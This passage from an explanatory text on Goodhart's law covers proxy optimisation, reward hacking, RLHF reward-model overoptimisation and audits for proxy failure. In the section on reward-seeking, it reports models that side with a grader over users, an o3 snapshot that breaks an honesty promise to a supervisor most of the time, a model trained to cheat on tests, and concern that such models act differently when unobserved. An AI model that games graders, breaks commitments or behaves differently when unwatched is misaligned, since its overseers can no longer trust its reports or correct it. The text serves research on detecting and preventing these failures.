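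Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, which is revenue plus engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The harm is limited here because the omitted features stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers features that can fall much further. For any level of true value, however low, complete optimisation of a fixed proxy that omits some feature eventually brings the true value down to that level or below it. This requires several assumptions:

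- All features draw on a shared limit.
- The true value rises continuously with every feature, and the proxy with every feature it includes.
- The possible states with at least a given true value form a closed and bounded set. Pushing the world far enough in any direction therefore makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the boundedness condition holds. If the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy whose optimisation keeps returning the world to an acceptable state.

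They also show when a proxy helps. A feature's *sensitivity* is the true value gained per unit of the shared limit spent on it. If the proxy covers the most sensitive features and the optimiser wastes nothing, small increases in the proxy also increase the true value. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start out seven times as sensitive as the other two features. This advantage shrinks as revenue and engagement grow, and it is gone when all four features equal 5, where the total peaks. A proxy that helps at first can therefore do harm when it is optimised further.

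### Why safe proxies are so rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that never mislead in reinforcement learning. In this setting, the proxy is a reward function and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

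Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worth less.

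The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same expected reward. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and if two linear functions do not point in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The same result holds for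 the set of nearly optimal policies, since that set still has room for a small change in any direction. But for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, a useful unhackable proxy exists.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about policies that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but they note that this hardly matters because an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards caused hacking in five of nine settings.

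A small error in the reward can still lead to a bad outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through an intermediate state to reach its real objective, which is worth a large reward $M$. After collecting the reward, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives a reward of $M/20$. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state instead of going on to the real objective, because a steady $M/20$ gives a higher average than an occasional $M$.

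### Where the path turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same linearity to explain why the true reward often rises first and falls later. They describe a policy $\pi$ by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later steps counting less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

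The expected reward is the dot product of the occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$ with the reward function $R$. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

Training on a proxy is like walking through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

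Suppose a robot has two hours to clean. Dusting a room takes one hour and washing a room takes two. If the robot dusts $x$ rooms and washes $y$ on average, then $x+2y\le2$. The true reward is $x+y$, but the proxy counts only washed rooms, so the angle between the two reward vectors is 45 degrees.

| Position | Rooms dusted | Rooms washed (proxy) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
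| Time runs out | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest proxy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

While the robot has spare time, it can wash more rooms without dusting fewer. After that, it dusts two fewer rooms for each additional room it washes, and it ends up with less than it had at the start.

A proxy closer to the true reward would have caused no decline. If the true reward were $x/4+y$, the angle between the two would be only 14 degrees, and giving up two dusted rooms for a washed one would be worthwhile. In this sketch, the true reward falls along the face only if the angle between proxy and true reward is greater than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face, here 27 degrees. A long path hits many faces, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along it. Each turn therefore takes the path further from the proxy's direction, which makes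 a decline more likely as optimisation continues.

To see how common declines are, the group generated many small artificial worlds, including grids with and without a cliff edge, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions. In each world, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

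The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. In most of the others, the true reward was highest under the hardest optimisation. The 19.3% includes drops of any size and depends on how the group sampled the rewards and worlds, so it isn't an estimate of how often the true reward drops in real systems. Designers don't choose proxies at random, and real tasks have far more states than the few hundred in these worlds.

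### Stopping before the decline

If moderate optimisation helps and extreme optimisation harms, the obvious remedy is to stop before it becomes harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls this Goldilocks' law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. But for any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on the present situation. The result shows that such a proxy exists, but an engineer would still need to find it and know how much to limit the agent.

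Karwowski and colleagues offer a definite stopping rule for an engineer who knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop before the first step, from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$, for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R\|$$

Here $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\|R\|$ is the size of the proxy's reward vector, after discarding any part of it that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

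A step lowers the return under some reward function within the angle $\theta$ exactly when the gain per unit of distance is below the limit. Stopping before the first such step therefore prevents any decline. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, as it does in steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst case across those reward functions.

In the robot sketch, the gain per unit of distance is 1 until the time runs out and 0.45 along the face. With $\theta$ at 45 degrees, the limit is 0.71, so the rule stops the robot at the turn, where the true reward peaks at 1.5. But if the engineer allows for 45 degrees and the true reward is $x/4+y$, the rule stops the robot at the same place, with a true reward of 0.75, although continuing would have raised it to 1.

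The experiments show the same trade-off. With the correct angle, the rule prevented a decline in every run but lost a lot of true reward. The ranges below cover the two training methods used.

| Type of world | Average true reward lost by stopping | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
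| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

Averaged over all runs, the loss was about 26%. For most of these tasks, optimising fully would have produced better results on average than stopping early. Even in runs where true reward declined, stopping early often lost more true reward than it saved. The line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to those runs implies that the rule helped only when the decline exceeded about a fifth of the range of true reward, though individual runs varied widely around the line. They recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

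The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the engineer believed, and the result can then be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy. Expert judgements may be expensive, but the engineer needs only enough to bound the angle, not one for every training step.

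## What happens when language models are trained against a proxy reward?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of language models get around this by collecting comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train a *reward model* to predict these choices. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, the reward $\hat r(x,y)$. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

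$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))}}$$

A lead of one point then means that people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

Next, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The score is a proxy in two ways, because the comparisons stand in for the quality of the answers and the reward model's output stands in for comparisons that nobody made.

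### How far the model has moved

There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the unchanged language model writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Both methods produce a new policy, meaning a new way of answering prompts.

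To express how hard either method has pushed, they usually calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the original one $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The unit of divergence is the *nat*. Suppose the new policy gives only answers that together made up 1% of the original policy's output, in the same proportions as before. Each is now 100 times as probable, so the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

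For best-of-n sampling, one can work out the divergence without seeing any answers. Let $u$ be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ answers all have to score lower. For the winning answer, $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 10 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the original model, picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. The formula does not depend on what the score measures, so always picking the longest of 1,000 answers would also give 5.9 nats.

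### Curves that rise and then fall

Testing whether a higher reward still means a better answer requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It scored the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained much smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

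The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The group fitted one curve to each method as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, differ between methods and between reward models. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$ |
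| Position of the peak | $d=\alpha/2\beta$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Whole gain lost at | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

With invented constants of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain from best-of-n sampling would peak at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, but reaching that would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, which is too many to sample in practice. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

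Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. They point out that their curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the constants changed smoothly with size, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came through a smaller $\beta$. Because $\beta$ sits in an exponent, a modest reduction matters a lot. With $\alpha=1$, cutting $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. (These are invented values again, chosen to show the effect.)

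More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once changed nothing.

The larger language model was no quicker to exploit the proxy's mistakes, at least over the small range of sizes tested. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

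KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning produced both less benefit and less damage, but the two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Some changes to a policy, such as writing "large" instead of "big", increase its divergence from the starting model without making its answers better or worse.

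During training, developers often reduce the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from its starting point, to keep the policy close to it. In these experiments, this *KL penalty* had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

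The gold score measures agreement with another neural network. The gold model and its proxies were all built from GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. An answer that the gold model and a proxy both overrate would count as an improvement in this experiment. Human approval might therefore peak earlier than the gold score did, though the experiment can't show whether it would.

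### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no tidy law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simple model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the pool relevant. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of responses. The policy then picks a relevant response, using the comparisons, but may move no more than $K$ nats on average from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over that starting policy is at most

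$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits, and the first comes from the KL budget. Moving a normal distribution upwards by $s$ gives a KL divergence of $s^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats allows a rise of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why performance in the earlier experiments at first rose with the square root of the divergence.

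The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt on average. The policy has no information about any others. Among $N$ draws from a normal distribution, the best one lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean on average, however cleverly the policy uses its data. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on a response of average quality.)

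Take 100,000 comparisons and suppose that a tenth of all responses are relevant to any one prompt. Then $\ln(1+2pM)$ is 9.9.

| KL budget in nats | Limit from the budget | Limit from the data | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0σ | 4.45σ | 2.0σ |
| 5 | 3.2σ | 4.45σ | 3.2σ |
| 9.9 | 4.45σ | 4.45σ | 4.45σ |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 4.45σ | 4.45σ |

Increasing the budget beyond 9.9 nats cannot raise the limit, and adding more data raises it very slowly. A million comparisons would raise it by 11%, to 4.9σ. Doubling the limit would take about $8\times10^{17}$ comparisons.

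Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that guarantees a minimum gain. It compares every pair within a fixed set of $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and then picks the best relevant one. In the example, the set has 447 responses, and about 45 of them are relevant to a given prompt. The best of 45 lies about 2.2σ above the mean, and choosing it uses 3.8 nats of the budget. The best achievable gain is therefore between 2.2σ and 4.45σ. As the data and the budget grow without limit, the ratio between the two bounds shrinks to $\sqrt2$. Both bounds also hold if annotators sometimes prefer the worse response, although the guaranteed gain is then smaller for limited data.

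The advice for an engineer is to let $K$ grow like $\ln(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by at most 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, where $K$ is roughly $\ln n-1$, that means sampling up to ten times as many answers, or about three times as many under the procedure with guaranteed gains. The law can't be used to choose the initial value of $K$, because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts.

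Aouad and colleagues add that a budget growing faster than this risks over-optimisation, but their theorems do not establish that risk. The proxy in their construction is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, so the policy gets, on average, exactly the reward that the proxy predicts. A larger budget therefore leaves the gain flat rather than lowering it. The gold score can fall only if the proxy makes systematic mistakes of the kind a trained network makes. The law marks the point at which further optimisation becomes useless, but it could become harmful earlier or later.

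To test the law, the group used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of them. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, to find the value of $n$ at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, the table compares four ways this peak might grow with $M$ (an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit).

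| The peak grows in line with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ (the proposed law) | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence that the returns to extra comparisons diminish steeply, but weak evidence for the square root, because $\ln M$ rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and its square root is almost linear in $\ln M$ over that range. The proposed law fitted significantly better than $\ln M$ for the two larger proxies, though by a small margin. When the group added noise that changed about a third of the labels, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, and the $R^2$ of the proposed law dropped as low as 0.947. The 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract is for the runs without noise.

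Two features of the design complicate the interpretation. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but all the test answers in the experiment were new to the proxies, so the proxies must have learned general features of good answers. They treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for this generalisation, but the experiment is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism behind it.

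The law also fitted when the researchers replaced best-of-n sampling with a calculation that shifts probability smoothly towards high-scoring answers, an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or ask people to judge the answers. They also did not fit a law to the divergence at which the peak occurs, which an engineer setting $K$ would most want to know.

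### A large error at a small divergence

The theory behind this law assumes normally distributed rewards, for which a small divergence from the original policy allows only a small gain in average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that this limit no longer holds if the original policy's rewards have a heavy tail. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

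Suppose the original policy's chance of producing an answer with a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, for any $t$ of at least 1. The average reward is then 1.5. If the policy changes so that one answer in 100 has a reward above 1,000, and the others stay as they were, the average reward rises by about 15, but the divergence from the original policy is only 0.15 nats. If one answer in 10,000 has a reward above 100,000 instead, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is only 0.002 nats. With normally distributed rewards of the same standard deviation, a rise of 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

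The trick works because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become. In the second case, the extreme answers are 100 billion times as probable as before, but the logarithm of that is only 25, and the policy gives such an answer only once in 10,000 times, so these answers add little to the divergence. Almost all the other answers are unchanged. If true quality has a light tail, such a small shift cannot raise it much, even though the proxy reward becomes enormous.

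The proof shows that the penalty permits bad policies, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow, perhaps with good results. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set value. They picture a model that can vary three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme raises the reward without using more divergence. Once they are extreme enough, the model can get more reward by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall and using the divergence to maintain the exploits. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, but it could distort the objective. For example, if developers clip a trading program's rewards to a fixed range, training gives the program no incentive to distinguish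 a large gain or loss from an enormous one.

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the group examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

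Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama would generate it with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a better method might find worse cases.

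If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Whichever is right, they conclude that a KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

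### Models that work out what the grader wants

Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with automatic graders, such as tests that a program has to pass. Gao and colleagues studied how this kind of optimisation affects scores. Another concern is that a capable model may learn about the grader itself.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives examples of each without the other. A simple game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it was not seeking reward because it had no concept of it. A model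 that considers cheating on a programming test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

The second example shows that reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling them apart requires changing what the model believes about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models may treat the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

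Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts. The documents describe a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. A second copy of the model gets documents with the two preferences swapped. For any one style, let $s_1$ be the share of programs written in it by the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $s_2$ the share written in it by the copy that believes the other authority does. The measure is the difference in log odds:

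$$\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1}-\ln\frac{s_2}{1-s_2}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader. The two authorities must conflict, because otherwise a model that acts to please users might treat a description of the grader's taste as evidence of what users like, and so look like a reward-seeker.

The group chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that no answer was better than another. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

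They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

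A second experiment gave the model a moral choice. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
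|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so documents describing a grader that rewards completion changed little. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect. The model then kept its promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished.

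Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results come from particular tasks, mostly programming, where training had been intense and clues about grading are common. The o3 snapshots are also not the model that OpenAI released. Another possible explanation is that later snapshots simply make better use of the documents. The small change in conflicts between other authorities is evidence against this, but it is not decisive, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it used the documents. The promise experiment, as reported, compares the grader only with the leadership. The documents also made both snapshots more honest in general, probably by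 drawing attention to honesty, enough to push the early snapshot well below its starting rate in both conditions.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3 but did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic graders. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 trend, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

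The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes. A trick that works on only one kind of task has about 1,000 chances to earn a reward if the episodes cover 10 kinds, but only about 10 chances if they cover 1,000. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can earn a reward in all 10,000 episodes either way. In the toy model, if training is diverse enough, reward-seeking dominates by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

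Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for testing such arguments. It quantifies how different training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. If variety does favour reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, that is a problem for developers, because adding variety is the standard way to stop a model from relying on a proxy. A wrong cue, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, stops helping the model once the data are varied enough, whereas winning the grader's approval is by definition rewarded however varied the data are.

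How dangerous this is remains disputed. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model would do well on safety tests because it would try to pass them, but might behave quite differently where nobody is checking. On the other hand, a model that reliably does what an accurate grader rewards is doing what its developers want, and the experiments measured whose preference a model follows, not what it does when no grader is present. The danger depends largely on why the model seeks approval, which the method cannot reveal. A model that values approval for its own sake would keep trying to satisfy any grader it believed existed, whereas one that seeks approval to protect some other aim would have no reason to continue once graders could no longer affect that aim.

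## How can one detect that a proxy and the outcome have parted?

A reward-seeking language model and a fraud model trained on incomplete labels can both look faultless by the measure used to train them. Detecting a gap between that measure and the outcome requires a measurement of the outcome that played no part in training. Such measurements are usually slow and expensive, so it matters where one uses them.

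### Plotting the proxy and the outcome together

The simplest test is to measure both the proxy and the outcome on the same tasks at a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and plot the two curves. If the proxy fails, the outcome starts to fall while the proxy keeps climbing, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to strong optimisation, which pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data and whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

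The warning sign is a falling outcome. The *proxy gap*, which Wang and colleagues define as the true reward minus the proxy reward, can widen even while the outcome is improving. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, stricter selection made the proxy overstate the goal more and more, but it also kept raising the goal's average value.

Chance can also produce a dip. Suppose people grade 500 answers from each checkpoint and find that 62% are good at one checkpoint and 60% at the next. The difference has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a two-point drop doesn't show a decline. A fall to 55% would be harder to attribute to chance. Using the same 500 prompts each time reduces the noise. Anyone who picks the checkpoint with the best outcome should measure it again on fresh prompts, because the highest of several noisy results is probably an overestimate.

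For a product already in use, a long-running experiment can show whether the proxy and the outcome have parted. Online platforms test most changes in *A/B tests*, which randomly assign users to the new version or the old one, usually for three days to three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, and lists several changes whose effect later switched direction.

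| Change for a random group of users | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent up after a year |

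Most of the experts thought that such reversals were rare, and that the public literature overrepresents them because they are more interesting. Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But systematic evidence is scarce, and teams usually stop an experiment early if its first results are very bad or very good, so nobody learns how those results would have changed. The known reversals mostly involve content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing, so teams working on these have the best reason to wait for later results.

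### Checking the top of the ranking

A proxy can correlate well with the outcome across all candidates and still fail among those it ranks highest, which are the ones people act on. Suppose a developer sorts answers into ten equal groups by proxy score. Average quality is 1 in the lowest group, 2 in the next, and so on up to 9 in the ninth, but only 5 in the highest, because many answers there exploit a flaw in the proxy. The correlation between a group's rank and its average quality is still 0.85, yet keeping only the top tenth of answers gives an average quality of 5, the same as choosing at random.

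To detect this, the developer has to grade extra answers with top proxy scores, chosen as strictly as the real system will choose them. If the system outputs the best of 100 answers, people should grade answers that each scored highest in a batch of 100. An ordinary random sample contains too few of these, since of 200 randomly chosen answers, about 20 come from the top tenth and two from the top 1%.

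A low correlation between proxy and outcome among the top scorers can also mislead, because correlation falls as selection narrows the range of scores, even when the selected candidates are the best. Comparing average outcomes is safer. If the top 1% by proxy score have worse outcomes on average than the next 9%, selection has become too strict for the proxy. If their outcomes are slightly better, the proxy is weak at that level, but selecting on it still does no harm.

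### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

A bank soon learns whether the transactions its model flags are fraudulent, because investigators check them, but it learns much less about the others. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the model flags 15 of 10,000 transactions at a cut-off of one half, and 10 of those are frauds. The 9,985 unflagged transactions include the other 90 frauds. If the bank looks only at investigated cases, it sees a respectable precision of 67% and no sign that its model misses nine frauds out of ten.

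To find out, the bank can draw a random sample of unflagged transactions and investigate each one as thoroughly as if the model had flagged it, for example by asking the customer. With a sample of 500, the chance of finding at least one missed fraud is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{90}{9985}\right)^{500}\approx 0.99$$

On average, the sample contains 4.5 missed frauds. If it contains five, the bank should estimate that it has missed about 100 in total, which puts recall at 9%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32 to 232 missed frauds (a recall of 4% to 24%), but it is precise enough to rule out the possibility that the model catches most frauds.

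A sample that contains no fraud is harder to interpret. If a share $p$ of the unflagged transactions is fraudulent, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. This is the *rule of three*, which says that after $n$ clean cases one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. For 500 clean transactions the limit is 0.6%, so up to 60 frauds could still have been missed. With 10 frauds caught, recall could be as low as 14%.

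Under the rule, the bank needs about 3,000 clean transactions to show that the model misses fewer than 10 frauds, and so catches at least half. The exact number is nearer 2,600 because the bank never draws the same transaction twice. Audits are even harder when the event is rarer. If one transaction in 1,000 were fraudulent, a sample of 500 would contain a missed fraud only about 40% of the time.

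Auditing the unflagged transactions with the highest scores instead is an efficient way to catch more fraud, but it doesn't test the model well. In the example, 165 unflagged transactions have a fraud probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and 32 of these are frauds. If the model can't detect some kind of fraud, however, those transactions have low scores, and only a random sample will include them at a predictable rate.

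### A sepsis model in other hospitals

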